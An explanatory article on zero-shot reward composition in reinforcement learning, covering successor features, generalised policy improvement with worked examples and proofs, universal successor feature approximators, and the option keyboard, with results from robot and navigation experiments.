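# Zero-shot composition of reward functions in reinforcement learning and the steering of trained agents at run time

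## Reward weights as commands to a trained agent

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program (the agent) learns by trial and error to maximize its total numerical reward. The designer normally fixes the reward before training, and changing it afterwards requires retraining. Zero-shot composition of reward functions avoids this retraining for certain changes. The designer splits the reward into several measurable signals, such as speed, energy use and collisions, and the agent learns about each of them. A person or another program can then give the agent a short list of numbers that set the weight of each signal, and the agent immediately acts on the weighted mixture.

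In *PROMO*, Mousa, Rachman and colleagues (2026) trained a single controller in simulation and ran it on a Unitree Go2, a commercial four-legged robot. The operator sets three weights that add up to one, for following the commanded speed and direction ("tracking"), keeping the body steady, and saving effort. With equal weights, the robot used 124.6 joules per metre on a recorded route, with an average position error of 0.53 metres. The team then replayed the route with 0.8 on saving effort and 0.1 on each of the others. Energy use fell to 102.3 joules per metre and the error grew to 0.62 metres. With 0.8 on tracking instead, the error fell to 0.41 metres and energy use rose to 169.6 joules per metre. These are averages over five runs per setting. The gait also changed, from low, compact steps under the effort-saving weights to longer ones under tracking, although nobody had specified a gait.

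In *AMOR* (2025), Alegre, Serifi and colleagues at Disney Research built a controller with seven such weights for robot characters that imitate recorded motion. They did so because a movement that looks right in simulation typically needs a much higher weight on smoothness once it runs on real hardware, and ordinary methods require another training run for every new guess at the weights.

### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

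*Fast reinforcement learning through the composition of behaviours* (Barreto, Hou and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that commutes from home to the office and buys coffee on the way. Café A has decent coffee and is on the shorter road, while Café B has better coffee but is on a longer road.

- The *state* is the agent's current situation, so far as it matters for what happens next. Here it is a place: "at home".
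- An *action* is one of the choices open in that state, such as taking the road to café A.
- A *policy*, written π, is a rule that gives an action for every state: from home go to café A, from café A go to the office.
- The *reward*, r, is the number that the agent receives after each step, for instance 3 on reaching a café with three-star coffee.
- The *discount factor*, γ, is a number from 0 up to (but not including) 1 that shrinks later rewards. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 10 counts as 10 now, 9 one step later and 8.1 the step after that.
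- The *return* is the discounted total, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ and so on. Three rewards of 10 in a row give a return of 27.1.
- The *action value*, Q^π(s, a), is the return to expect from taking action a in state s and following policy π from then on. At home, the action value of "take the road to café A" covers the whole trip to the office, and not only the first stretch of road.

The *dynamics* of the environment are the probabilities of reaching each next state, given the current state and action. They describe, for example, which roads lead where or how a robot's leg responds to a motor. An optimal policy achieves the highest expected return from every state.

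### The composed reward

The command itself is a formula. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, write the reward for a single step as

r = w₁·φ₁ + w₂·φ₂ + … + w_d·φ_d

Each φ (phi) is a reward feature, a signal the designer can measure at every step. Each w is a weight that sets how much its feature counts. The composed reward is the weighted sum of the features, and only the weights change from one command to the next.

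In the commute example, the road through café A has length 4, and the café has three-star coffee and five-star food. Suppose the agent is in a hurry and has already had breakfast, so the weights are −1.5 on distance, 1 on coffee and 0 on food. Ignoring discounting, the trip is worth (−1.5 × 4) + (1 × 3) + (0 × 5) = −3. If the agent is hungry, the weight on food rises to 1 and the same trip is worth 2.

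A positive weight rewards more of a feature, and a negative weight penalizes it. *The Option Keyboard* (Barreto, Borsa and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of one feature for walking and another for grasping an object. Weights of 1 and 1 reward both, most of all when the agent does them at the same time, while weights of 1 and −1 reward walking without grasping objects.

Zero is the easiest weight to misread. A weight of zero on collisions means that they do not affect the composed reward, not that the robot will avoid them. If the quickest way across a room goes through a vase, the robot loses no reward for hitting it. Anything that no feature measures also has no effect on the reward.

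Only the proportions between the weights matter. If the operator doubles all of them, every trip doubles in value and the ranking of trips stays the same. The weights therefore set how much of one feature the agent will trade for another, such as extra distance for better coffee. Café B has five-star coffee and three-star food. For the hurried agent, its two extra coffee stars add 2 to the reward and each unit of distance subtracts 1.5, so the detour is worthwhile only if it adds less than about 1.33 units of road. For the hungry agent, the two cafés tie at eight stars each, so no detour is worthwhile.

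Because of this freedom of scale, many systems require the weights to be zero or more and to add up to one, so the designer has to build any negative sign into the feature. In PROMO, for example, "efficiency" is a penalty on motor torque, joint acceleration and abrupt commands, and a higher weight increases that penalty. Mousa and colleagues also drew their training weights from between 0.1 and 0.8, so the robot was never trained on a command that gives any of the three features zero weight. The operator's weights also don't control the whole reward, because the terms for proper steps, even use of the feet and a normal posture always apply at the same strength. When Mousa and colleagues tried other arrangements in simulation, such as dropping these terms or letting the operator adjust them through a fourth weight, the share of falls rose from 6% to as much as 21.8%.

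### What "zero-shot" means

Touati, Rapin and Ollivier (2022), in *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?*, define a zero-shot agent as one that first learns about its environment without any rewards and can then immediately solve any task there, meaning any reward function, with no additional planning or learning. They note that a trivial solution is to list every possible reward to some level of precision and learn a policy for each in advance. But the list grows very quickly with the number of features. If each feature can only be wanted, unwanted or ignored, ten features already allow 3¹⁰ = 59,049 commands, and the number increases without limit as the weights get finer. A useful method therefore has to cover many commands with a modest amount of learning.

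*A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues, 2025) considers how much computation an agent may do after the command arrives. It rules out fine-tuning and planning because both produce policies that the agent had not already stored. For computation in general, it offers a strict test called "instant extraction", which requires that the work of getting a policy for the new reward not grow with the number of behaviours stored. Among methods that fail this test, the paper finds no agreed boundary between those that count as zero-shot and those that don't. Generalised policy improvement (GPI), which picks each action by comparing what every stored policy would earn from it, fails the test because its computation grows with every policy added. Most experiments use only a handful of policies, so the extra computation is slight and it seems reasonable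 to keep calling the method zero-shot.

Weights can specify only rewards that are weighted sums of the listed features, so they cannot express every task. Behavioural foundation models aim to widen this range. They train without task rewards, then produce a policy for whatever reward is given later. However, Touati and colleagues note that with a finite number of features, exactly optimal behaviour is still guaranteed only for rewards that are weighted sums of those features.

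All this assumes that the environment stays the same. In the formal set-up of Barreto and colleagues, the states, actions, dynamics and discount factor are fixed, and each choice of weights defines a new task. One of their illustrations is a producer whose production line is stable while the prices of its goods change. A new price list corresponds to a new set of weights. If a machine breaks down, however, the dynamics change, and new weights cannot represent that. Ice or a heavy load likewise changes a robot's dynamics. The robot may cope if its training included such conditions, but the weights do not help it do so.

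"Zero-shot" has a second meaning in robotics that is easily confused with this one. Mousa and colleagues use "zero-shot" transfer to mean that a controller trained in simulation worked on the physical robot without retraining. Their controller is also a preference-conditioned policy, a single policy that takes the weights as an input and practised with many different weights during training. A new setting on the robot therefore falls within the range it has already practised. An agent that combines two or three separately learned policies may never have practised anything like the mixture. The two look alike to the operator because neither agent learns or plans after the command arrives, but they can fail in different situations.

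### Other ways to redirect an agent

A designer can retrain an agent on any reward they can write down. However, this takes time, and the designer sees the effect of a choice of weights only after retraining finishes.

Planning with a model of the environment also accepts any reward. The agent learns to predict what each action leads to, and for each new reward it searches through imagined courses of action for a good one. This requires no new learning, but the search can be slow, and a good model is hard to obtain in a complex environment. Barreto, Hou and colleagues place the method of successor features, which stores the predicted total of each reward feature under a known policy, between planning and ordinary learning. In the commute example, an ordinary agent stores three numbers for the choice it faces at home, one value for each road. An agent with successor features stores nine, the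 predicted coffee, food and distance for each road, while a planning agent has to store the map.

A third option is to name a state for the agent to reach, such as "be at the office". This is convenient when the user cares about an end point, but it doesn't specify how the agent should get there. Touati and colleagues observe that such methods cannot handle dense rewards, which the agent receives throughout a task. "Use less energy while walking" calls for a dense reward and has no end point to name.

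Robot operators can also set the gait directly, by choosing the step timing or stance width. Mousa and colleagues distinguish these gait settings, which specify how the robot should move, from weights, which specify what it should prioritise. An operator who uses weights gives up control over how the robot moves, which saves effort but makes unexpected behaviour more likely.

### Where the idea came from

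The mathematics goes back to Dayan (1993), who argued in *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning* that a learning system should represent two states similarly if similar states tend to follow them. The resulting *successor representation* records, for a fixed policy, how often the agent can expect to visit each state in future, with later visits discounted. For example, if the policy is "home, café A, office" and the discount factor γ is 0.9, the entry for café A starting from home is 0.9, because the agent gets there one step later. If the café gives a reward of 3 and no other state gives any, the value of being at home is 0.9 × 3 = 2.7. If the café's reward rises to 5, the value becomes 4.5, and the agent has nothing to relearn because the representation stores where the policy leads separately from the rewards.

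More than two decades later, Barreto and colleagues at DeepMind replaced visits to states with totals of reward features, which made the idea usable when there are too many states to list. They also added GPI to get new behaviour from several old policies. They released the paper in 2016 and presented it at NeurIPS in 2017.

The idea of treating weights as something to play came separately, from "Toward a new view of action selection: The subgoal keyboard", a talk that Richard Sutton, a founder of the field, gave at a workshop in Barbados in 2016. Sutton compared an agent's actions to the keys of a piano. An ordinary agent presses one key at a time, and every note has the same length. To make music it would need longer notes and chords, or in Sutton's words "something larger than actions, but more combinatorial than the conventional notion of options". (An option is a course of action that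 runs for several steps and then ends.) The option keyboard, which Barreto and colleagues presented in 2019, is an attempt to build this. Each list of weights is a chord, and the agent can play one after another.

*The Alberta Plan for AI Research* (2022), which Sutton co-wrote, later included the idea in the eleventh of its twelve steps. The plan leaves open whether a chord is a fixed blend of separately learned options or defines a new problem for which the agent learns a new option. Only the fixed blend would give new behaviour without new learning.

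### Three questions about any such command

For a command given as reward weights to work, the reward features must be able to express what the user wants, the agent must be capable of the behaviour this requires, and its behaviour must follow the weights.

No choice of weights in the commute example can express a preference for a quiet café, because no feature measures noise. Weights can also fail to express a preference about things the features do measure. Suppose one feature is 1 when the agent gets coffee, another is 1 when it gets food, and the user wants either but not both. Coffee alone and food alone should each earn 1, so both weights must be 1, but then getting both earns 2 instead of 0. Adding a third feature that is 1 when the agent gets both, with a weight of −2, fixes this. What the weights can express is therefore limited by the list of features, which someone had to choose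 before knowing what users would want.

Reward weights may also express a preference that the agent has no policy to carry out. On the map used by Barreto, Hou and colleagues, the best trip under weights of −1.5 for distance, 1 for coffee and 1 for food goes to café A, then café B, then the office. They note that their agent would never make this trip unless it already knew a policy that connects the two cafés.

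Even an agent with a wide repertoire may fail to match the right behaviour to the right weights. In *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning*, de las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues (2026) define controllability as the degree to which a change in the weights changes behaviour in the intended way. They show that the field's usual scores can miss it completely. The most common score measures how good and how varied an agent's collected results are, but not which weights led to which result, so an agent that ignores the weights can still do well. They propose using a rank correlation, where 1 means perfect agreement in order, to check whether raising a weight tends to raise the amount of that feature. Mousa and colleagues ran a check of this kind on their controller in simulation and got an average of 0.84 over 100 settings. They also tested four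 settings on the physical robot. In slow walking, moving from equal weights to 0.8 on stability reduced the largest body tilt from 0.127 to 0.116 radians, but the error in the robot's speed rose from 0.33 to 2.20 metres per second.

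## Successor features and generalised policy improvement

When an agent receives new reward weights, it has to predict what its existing policies would earn under them and then choose an action. Successor features let it make these predictions with little computation, and generalised policy improvement (GPI) is a rule for choosing the action. Together they can lead to behaviour that no stored policy would produce, but they can also miss the best behaviour even when every prediction is exact.

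### From rewards to successor features

In symbols, the action value of action a in state s under a fixed policy π is

Q(s, a) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

E stands for the expected value, the average over everything that chance may bring. With two reward features, the reward at step t is w₁φ₁(t) + w₂φ₂(t), where φ₁(t) is the amount of feature 1 at that step. Putting this into the formula gives

Q(s, a) = E[w₁φ₁(1) + w₂φ₂(1) + γw₁φ₁(2) + γw₂φ₂(2) + …]

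The weights are the same at every step and do not depend on chance, so they can come outside the expectation. Sorting the terms by feature then gives

Q(s, a) = w₁ × E[φ₁(1) + γφ₁(2) + …] + w₂ × E[φ₂(1) + γφ₂(2) + …]

Neither expectation contains a weight any more. They are the successor features ψ₁(s, a) and ψ₂(s, a), the expected discounted total of each reward feature if the agent takes action a and follows π afterwards. The same steps work for any number of features, so

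Q(s, a) = ψ(s, a)·w

where the dot means "multiply each successor feature by its weight and add the results".

Suppose a delivery robot has one feature that counts parcels delivered and another that counts bumps into furniture. Its policy always leads to one parcel on the first step, two bumps on the second, and one parcel and one bump on the third. With γ = 0.9, the successor feature for parcels is 1 + 0.81 = 1.81 and the one for bumps is 1.8 + 0.81 = 2.61. If a parcel has a weight of 2 and a bump has a weight of −1, the policy's value is (2 × 1.81) − 2.61 = 1.01. Adding up the discounted rewards directly (2, −2 and 1 before discounting) gives the same number. If the owner changes the weight on bumps to −3, the value becomes 3.62 − 7.83 = −4.21, which the owner can calculate without having the robot make another delivery.

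The agent still has to learn ψ in the first place. Barreto and colleagues point out that successor features obey a Bellman equation, which expresses a long-run total as the amount from the next step plus the discounted total from there on:

ψ(s, a) = E[φ(s, a, s′) + γψ(s′, π(s′))]

Here s′ is the next state and π(s′) is the action the policy takes there. After the robot's first step, the discounted totals still to come are 0.9 parcels and 2.9 bumps. The equation gives 1 + (0.9 × 0.9) = 1.81 parcels and 0 + (0.9 × 2.9) = 2.61 bumps, as before.

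Ordinary action values obey the same equation with the reward in place of the feature, so any method that learns action values can also learn successor features. In temporal-difference learning, a common method, the agent adds the features it observes at each step to its discounted prediction for the next state, then moves its earlier prediction part of the way towards that sum. The agent can also learn from a different policy's data, because it only needs to know what happened after action a and what π would do next.

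### Evaluating an old policy under a new reward

Multiplying stored successor features by new weights is a form of generalised policy evaluation (GPE), which computes the value of a known policy under many rewards. It does not change the policy. When the weight on bumps goes from −1 to −3, the estimated value of the robot's policy falls from 1.01 to −4.21, but a robot that keeps following that policy will bump into the furniture as often as before.

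To behave differently, the agent has to choose actions by the new values. The classic method is policy improvement, which goes back to the mathematician Richard Bellman in the 1950s. In every state, the agent picks the action with the highest action value under its current policy. An action's value is the expected return from taking that action now and then following the current policy. By Bellman's theorem, choosing actions this way in every state gives a policy at least as good as the old one.

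### The GPI rule and its proof

GPI extends Bellman's step from one policy to several. Suppose the agent has stored the successor features ψ₁, ψ₂ and so on of several base policies. (From here on the number refers to the policy, and each ψ is a full list of features.) Given weights w, it chooses

π(s) = the action a with the highest value of max over i of ψᵢ(s, a)·w

For each action, the agent computes the value under every base policy and keeps the highest. It then takes the action with the largest of these values. With four base policies, eight actions and four features, one decision takes 4 × 8 × 4 = 128 multiplications. The agent repeats this in every state, so it can draw on different base policies in different states. Barreto and colleagues contrast this with an earlier method by Mehta and colleagues, which chooses a single old policy at the outset.

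The GPI theorem says that the resulting policy is at least as good as every base policy, from every state and for every first action. The proof for exact values is short. Write Qᵢ(s, a) for the action value of base policy πᵢ under the new weights, and Q_max(s, a) for the highest of these values. Then for every base policy,

Qᵢ(s, a) = E[r + γQᵢ(s′, πᵢ(s′))]
≤ E[r + γQ_max(s′, πᵢ(s′))]
≤ E[r + γQ_max(s′, π(s′))]

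The top line is the Bellman equation. The middle line follows because Q_max is never below Qᵢ, and the bottom line follows because the GPI policy π picks the action with the highest Q_max. The bottom line is the same whichever base policy the argument started from, so it is also at least as large as the best of them:

Q_max(s, a) ≤ E[r + γQ_max(s′, π(s′))]

The same inequality applies to the Q_max on the right-hand side. Using it there gives

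Q_max(s, a) ≤ E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²Q_max(s″, π(s″))]

where s″ is the state after s′. After n such steps, the right-hand side consists of n rewards that the agent really collects by following π, plus a remainder multiplied by γⁿ. The remainder shrinks to zero as n grows, because γ is below 1 and the rewards are bounded. What is left is the action value of the GPI policy itself, so this value is at least Q_max(s, a).

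Barreto and colleagues prove a more general version that allows for errors in the predictions. They also bound the shortfall from the optimum by a quantity that grows with the distance between the new weights and the nearest weights the agent trained on.

If different base policies are best in different states, the GPI policy does strictly better than each of them somewhere. If one base policy is best everywhere, GPI is the same as Bellman's improvement step. Alver and Precup (2021) note in *Constructing a Good Behavior Basis for Transfer Using Generalized Policy Updates* that GPI can also choose an action that none of the base policies would choose in that state. But they add that the guarantee is of limited value by itself, because it doesn't specify how large the gain will be, and a policy that only matches weak base policies may not be very useful.

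### An example with two junctions

A small example shows both the strength and the weakness of the rule. There are two goods, A and B, and an agent that starts at junction 1. It can leave there with 10 units of A or 10 units of B, or go on to junction 2. At junction 2 it can leave with 8 units of A, with 8 units of B, or with 7 units of each. There is no discounting. (The proof still holds, because every trip ends within two steps and leaves no remainder.)

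The agent has learned two base policies. The A policy was best when only A counted, so it takes the 10 units of A at junction 1 and would take the 8 units of A at junction 2. The B policy does the same for B. The user now weights both goods equally, at 0.5 each.

| Action | Goods if the A policy takes over afterwards | Goods if the B policy takes over afterwards | Highest value under (0.5, 0.5) |
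|---|---|---|---|
| Junction 1: leave with A | (10, 0) | (10, 0) | 5 |
| Junction 1: leave with B | (0, 10) | (0, 10) | 5 |
| Junction 1: go on | (8, 0) | (0, 8) | 4 |
| Junction 2: leave with A | (8, 0) | (8, 0) | 4 |
| Junction 2: leave with B | (0, 8) | (0, 8) | 4 |
| Junction 2: leave with both | (7, 7) | (7, 7) | 7 |

If the agent starts at junction 2, GPI picks the exit with both goods, which is worth 7. Neither base policy would take that exit, but both have correct successor features for it, because the trip ends there and leaves no further choices for either policy to make.

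If the agent starts at junction 1, GPI exits immediately with 10 units of a single good, worth 5. Had it continued to junction 2, it would have chosen the mixed exit, worth 7. It exits early because GPI values continuing by what the A policy or the B policy would do at junction 2, and each would take 8 units of a single good, worth 4.

Every prediction in the table is correct, and the theorem holds because each base policy earns 5 from junction 1 and so does GPI. The loss comes from GPI's rule, which considers only one change at a time to what a base policy would do. It also occurs when the weights are unequal. If the two weights sum to one, the mixed exit is best whenever the weight on A is between 0.3 and 0.7, and GPI always misses it from junction 1.

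A second round of improvement fixes the problem. The GPI policy takes (7, 7) at junction 2, so its successor features for going on from junction 1 are (7, 7), worth 7. Leaving is worth only 5, so an agent that improves on the GPI policy goes on. A longer route can need more rounds. Suppose an earlier junction 0 had exits that give 12 units of one good, worth 6. After the second round, the agent would still leave there, because the GPI policy evaluated in that round leaves at junction 1, which is worth only 5. The agent would need a third round to reach the mixed exit.

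Each extra round requires successor features that the agent has not stored. In this example, one use of the Bellman equation supplies them. In a large environment, the agent has to gather experience or plan with a model to find out where the GPI policy leads, and since the GPI policy is different for different weights, it may have to do so again for the next command. The behaviour is then no longer zero-shot. Barreto and colleagues also note that once the GPI policy joins the set, it dominates the older policies for that particular reward, so the next round is just ordinary policy improvement. (A base policy trained on a suitable mixture of the goods would also have avoided the problem.)

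### The 2017 experiments

Barreto and colleagues tested the method on navigation and on a simulated robot arm. In the navigation test, an agent starts in one of four connected rooms and must reach a goal in the farthest one. On the way it can pick up 12 objects of three kinds by passing over them. Reaching the goal always gives a reward of 1, but the reward for each kind of object is a random number between −1 and 1 that changes every 20,000 steps. Each agent faced 250 of these reward settings in a row.

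The successor-feature agent had four features, one for each kind of object and one for the goal, and it estimated their weights from the rewards it received. For each new setting, it also began to learn and store the successor features of a new policy. The researchers compared it with standard Q-learning, restarted at every change, and with a policy-reuse agent, a version of Q-learning that sometimes follows an old policy while it learns a new one. Over 30 runs, the policy-reuse agent's average return was about twice that of standard Q-learning, and the successor-feature agent's was more than twice that of the policy-reuse agent.

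Part of this advantage could have come from representing values as features times weights, so the team also ran the agent with GPI switched off. That version started better than the policy-reuse agent but ended up collecting reward at about the same rate, while the agent with GPI stayed well ahead of both. This is good evidence that combining old policies mattered, but weaker evidence about zero-shot behaviour, because the agents kept learning throughout each setting and the average return reflects that learning. Barreto and colleagues do show that after only 200 steps in a new setting, the agent already had a good estimate of the reward function and, through its old policies, an informative estimate of the values.

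They also tested imperfect features. Some agents learned their features from data that Q-learning collected in the first 20 settings. These agents reached good performance faster than the one with perfect hand-made features, possibly because the learned features were active in most places and so gave a more frequent learning signal. In another test, performance fell only gradually when they added random noise to the features and put in 15 worthless objects of six new kinds, which the agent also had to predict.

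The arm experiment comes closer to a zero-shot test. The task is to move the tip of a two-jointed arm to one of 12 targets, and the agents trained on only four of them, with 200,000 steps each. The successor-feature agent had one feature per target, which measured how close the tip was to it, so a command was a weight of 1 on one target's feature and 0 on the other eleven. The comparison agent was a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that learns action values, which received the target's coordinates as input.

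On each training target, the successor-feature agent quickly came close to the performance of a DQN trained on that target alone. Its performance on the other targets rose at the same time, including the eight for which it had no policy. However, the agent had measured its distance to all 12 targets throughout training. The test therefore shows that four policies could be reused for new weights on familiar features, as the method is designed to allow, but not that the agent could handle a target it had never measured.

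These results depend on how well the agent learns ψ. *Full-Gradient Successor Feature Learning for Multi-Task Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Shrirao, Priyadarshi and Diddigi, 2026) returns to a four-room world and a two-joint arm. In temporal-difference learning, the agent moves each prediction towards a target that itself contains another prediction. The usual method treats this target as fixed, and training with neural networks can then oscillate or diverge. Shrirao and colleagues also accounted for changes in the target. They then tested agents trained each way on every task, using GPI to choose actions. The average return was 3.38 in the four rooms, against 0.41 with the usual training, and 71.71 on the arm, against 38.68. They ran each configuration only three times, but the gaps are large. Since both groups of agents used GPI, a poor result from GPI may come from badly learned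 predictions, which is a different problem from the one at the two junctions.

### Actual rewards in place of hand-made features

When a designer does not know which features to measure, the agent can try to learn them. But successor features are totals of those features, so every change in the features makes the stored predictions out of date. *Predictive representations* (2024), a review of the field, points out that the features must also describe the new paths the agent takes as its policy changes. Barreto, Borsa and colleagues (2018), in *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement*, found that learning the features and the successor features at the same time was unstable in practice.

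When the underlying features are unknown, the rewards of the training tasks can be used as the features instead. Suppose there are two underlying features, and one training task rewards their sum, r₁ = φ₁ + φ₂, while another rewards their difference, r₂ = φ₁ − φ₂. Then φ₁ is half of r₁ + r₂, and φ₂ is half of r₁ − r₂. Any weighted sum of the two features is therefore also a weighted sum of the two rewards, so the agent doesn't need to know φ₁ and φ₂. In general, this works if there are as many linearly independent training tasks as underlying features, meaning that none of these tasks' rewards is a weighted sum of the others.

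The successor features then become ordinary action values. Each one is the value of one training policy under the reward of one training task, so four policies and four tasks give 16 sets of action values. The agent can learn all of them from the rewards it receives, so errors in learned features do not carry over into the successor features.

The 2018 team tried this in a much harder version of the object-collecting task. The agent moved around a three-dimensional room with eight possible actions and saw only 84-by-84-pixel images from its own viewpoint. The room held five televisions, five balls, five hats and five balloons. When the agent picked up an object, another of the same kind appeared at a random place. Each episode lasted a minute. A task was a list of four numbers, one reward per kind of object. The agent trained on four tasks, each rewarding a single kind, and the team tested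 it on nine others, some with only positive rewards, some with only negative ones and some with both.

One version of the agent learned only the four weights during the test, estimating them from the rewards. If a user supplied the weights, it would not need to learn anything. The agent performed well on the new tasks almost immediately, including tasks with negative rewards, which it had never met in training. Learning from scratch in this environment takes hundreds of millions of steps. Three comparison agents that had to learn each new task by ordinary methods started far behind, although on some tasks they eventually caught up or did better.

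A second version used GPI in the same way but also learned a policy for the new task and added it to the set, which gives a rough measure of what GPI missed. On tasks with only positive rewards, the extra policy made almost no difference, and the agent kept switching among its four old ones. On tasks with negative rewards, the agent gradually came to rely on the extra policy and did better than with GPI alone. The old policies had only ever collected objects, which apparently made them more useful for collecting other mixtures than for avoiding things.

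Barreto and colleagues also repeated the test with four training tasks that always gave the third and fourth kinds of object the same reward, so no weighted sum of the four could reward the two kinds differently. Performance fell on some tasks that needed this distinction, but generally not by much.

They give a more serious warning about the opposite case, in which the features can express everything but the policies are useless. If each of the four original training tasks penalised one kind of object instead of rewarding it, weighted sums of the rewards would still cover the same tasks, since a weight of −1 turns a penalty into a reward. But standing still would be an optimal policy for all four. If the agent had learned to stand still in each, its successor features would predict no pickups beyond the next step. GPI would then move to collect an object only if a single action could reach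 it, and would otherwise rate all directions equally.

### Universal successor feature approximators

So far the agent has needed a separate set of successor features for every base policy. Borsa, Barreto and colleagues (2018), in *Universal Successor Features Approximators*, replaced these with one neural network that takes a description of the policy as an extra input. The description, z, is the list of weights for which that policy is optimal. The action value becomes

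Q(s, a, w, z) = ψ(s, a, z)·w

Here w specifies the reward that the agent has to earn now, and z specifies the policy that the network makes predictions about. The two can differ: with z at (1, 0) and w at (0.5, 0.5), the formula gives the value of the A policy from the two-junction example to a user who wants both goods. An earlier kind of network, the universal value function approximator, has a single input for both purposes, so it can evaluate only the policy that is best for the given reward.

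During training, the agent pursues one of its training tasks and collects data. It then draws many values of z, for example at random near that task's weights, and updates the successor features for all of them from the same data, so it can learn about policies it never carries out. Because the policies share one network, what the agent learns about one can also help with another. To reduce computation, Borsa and colleagues had the network process the camera image once and bring in z only at a late stage.

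Given new weights, the agent can apply GPI to any set of policies by choosing values of z. It can use the policies for the training tasks, as before. It can also set z equal to the new weights to get the network's policy for them, which makes it much like a preference-conditioned policy. The training policies may not suit the new task, but the network's predictions may be wrong for a policy far from its training.

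Borsa and colleagues illustrated the benefit with a problem much like the two junctions. A traveller in a new city can go straight to the best coffee shop, which has no food, or to the best restaurant, which has no coffee. She can also put some effort into research first, which adds five places that serve both to her options. If she wants coffee and food equally (weights of about 0.71 each), going straight to either place earns a reward of 0.71, while doing the research and picking the most balanced place earns about 0.93. An agent using GPI with one policy for coffee and one for food never does the research, because one policy would still go to the coffee shop afterwards and the other to the restaurant, so the effort would be wasted.

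The universal network, trained on the same two tasks, soon came close to the best possible result. It did so because, when the agent updates the successor features for an equal mixture during training, it assumes that the next action will be the best one for that mixture. The prediction for "do the research" therefore comes to include the balanced place. The two-junction agent lacked this extra evaluation, which the universal network's training carries out before the command arrives instead of after it.

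The results in the three-dimensional room were less one-sided. The team trained the network on the four single-object tasks, sampling z close to those tasks. Over ten runs, the network did considerably better on new tasks than universal value function approximators. But GPI with the four training policies worked better than using the network's policy for the new task alone, and adding that policy to the four sometimes reduced performance, especially when there were negative rewards. GPI chooses the action with the highest estimated value under any of the policies, so an overestimate for one policy can determine the action. When the team sampled z from a wider range in training, using the new task's policy alone became almost as good as GPI, though this comparison had only three runs.

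Later research on zero-shot agents often uses a single policy chosen directly for the new reward. *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning from Low Quality Data* (2023) describes the usual procedure. A network learns successor features for a family of policies, a regression finds the weights that best fit some examples of the new reward, and the agent follows the policy for those weights. Because the agent does not compare several policies, the GPI theorem does not guarantee that it will do at least as well as its other policies would have. Its performance depends on how well the network has learned the chosen policy.

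A universal network still assumes that the dynamics stay the same. *Robust Successor Features* (Nikulski, Jonsson and colleagues, 2026) tested one in grid worlds where both the rewards and the dynamics varied. The network scored 86.7% on the paper's measure of policy accuracy, compared with 93.6% for a network that also took a description of the dynamics as input.

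## The option keyboard: changing the weights while the agent acts

Under GPI as described so far, an agent receives one list of weights and acts on it for the rest of the task. *The Option Keyboard* (Barreto, Borsa and colleagues, 2021) compares this to a pianist who can play only a single endless chord. But many tasks call for different priorities at different moments. A hungry agent, for example, should look for food until it has eaten enough and then leave food alone. The option keyboard lets a player, which can be a person or a learned program, send new weights while the agent acts.

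### Options and the "terminate" action

*Temporal Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning with the Successor Representation* (Machado, Barreto and colleagues, 2023) gives the standard definition of an option, which has three parts: the states in which it can start, a policy to follow while it runs, and a termination condition that gives the probability of stopping in each state. McGill University's lecture slides *More on Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2025) give the example of a robot that goes forward if there is no obstacle in front of it. This option could end when the robot gets close to a wall.

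For a list of weights to define an option, the composed reward must determine both what the option does and when it stops. Barreto and colleagues therefore add an artificial action, "terminate", to the agent's ordinary ones. It changes nothing in the environment, but it ends the option and earns a termination bonus, which the reward features specify. At every step, the agent compares this bonus with the most it can expect from carrying on. With a bonus of 2, it stops if the best continuation is worth 1.5 and carries on if it is worth 2.5. For an option that walks to a door, the designer can use a reward feature that is 1 for terminating at the door and 0 for everything else. The same comparison determines where an option can start, since it cannot start in a state where it would terminate at once.

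Some stopping rules depend on what has happened since the option began. To stop after eating one item, for example, the agent has to know whether it has already eaten, which it can't tell from its current position. The keyboard therefore lets reward features depend on the option's history. In practice the agent needs to remember very little, such as whether it has eaten or how many steps it has taken.

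Barreto and colleagues prove that reward features of this kind can represent every deterministic option, meaning one whose policy and stopping rule involve no chance. The reward is 0 for whatever the option would do next, including stopping, and negative for anything else. The agent can therefore get the highest possible total, 0, only by following the option exactly.

### From weights to actions

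Suppose the designer has defined d reward features and the agent has learned one base option for each, which is the best option when only that feature counts. To combine the base options, the agent needs to know what each would earn under every feature. That takes d² value functions, so ten features need a hundred. The agent can learn them all from the same experience by following one base option, occasionally switching to another at random, and updating all d² value functions after every step.

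A command then runs as follows:

1. The player looks at the current state and sends a list of weights.
2. For every base option and every action, including "terminate", the keyboard multiplies the stored values by the weights and adds them up (GPE).
3. The agent picks the action with the highest value under any base option (GPI).
4. If this is an ordinary action, the agent carries it out and returns to step 2 with the same weights. If it is "terminate", control goes back to the player, along with the total discounted reward that the task has paid in the meantime.

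The GPI theorem still applies, so if the stored values are exact, the combined option earns at least as much composed reward as any base option would. Once it has the weights, the keyboard needs no further learning, so each command is zero-shot. But a program that chooses the weights usually has to learn which ones to send, so the whole system may need a lot of training on a new task.

A learned player chooses a list of weights instead of an action. If the discount factor is 0.9 and an option runs for three steps, with a task reward of 1 on the last, the keyboard returns a reward of 0.81. The player then multiplies the value of what comes next by 0.9³ = 0.729. With this adjustment, standard methods such as Q-learning work unchanged, and the player makes far fewer decisions than an agent that chooses every action. Barreto and colleagues add that the player can make up for imperfect options.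 For example, if a command to walk north makes a robot drift east, the next command can steer it back.

Machado and colleagues counted how many different options the weights produce in two small grid worlds, using ten base options that the agent had discovered by itself. Each weight was either 0 or 1, which allows 1,023 combinations besides all zeros. These produced 115 distinct options in an open room and 137 in a world of four rooms, where two options counted as the same if they ended in the same set of places. The totals are much smaller than 1,023 because some base options cancel each other out and different combinations can lead to the same result. Still, the combinations ended in 96 of the open room's 100 squares, while the ten base options ended in only 16.

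### The foraging world

Barreto and colleagues first tested the keyboard in a 12-by-12 grid whose opposite edges connect. The agent moves up, down, left or right and collects food. One kind of food contains a unit of nutrient 1, another a unit of nutrient 2, and a third a unit of each. The agent's stock of each nutrient falls by 0.05 at every step.

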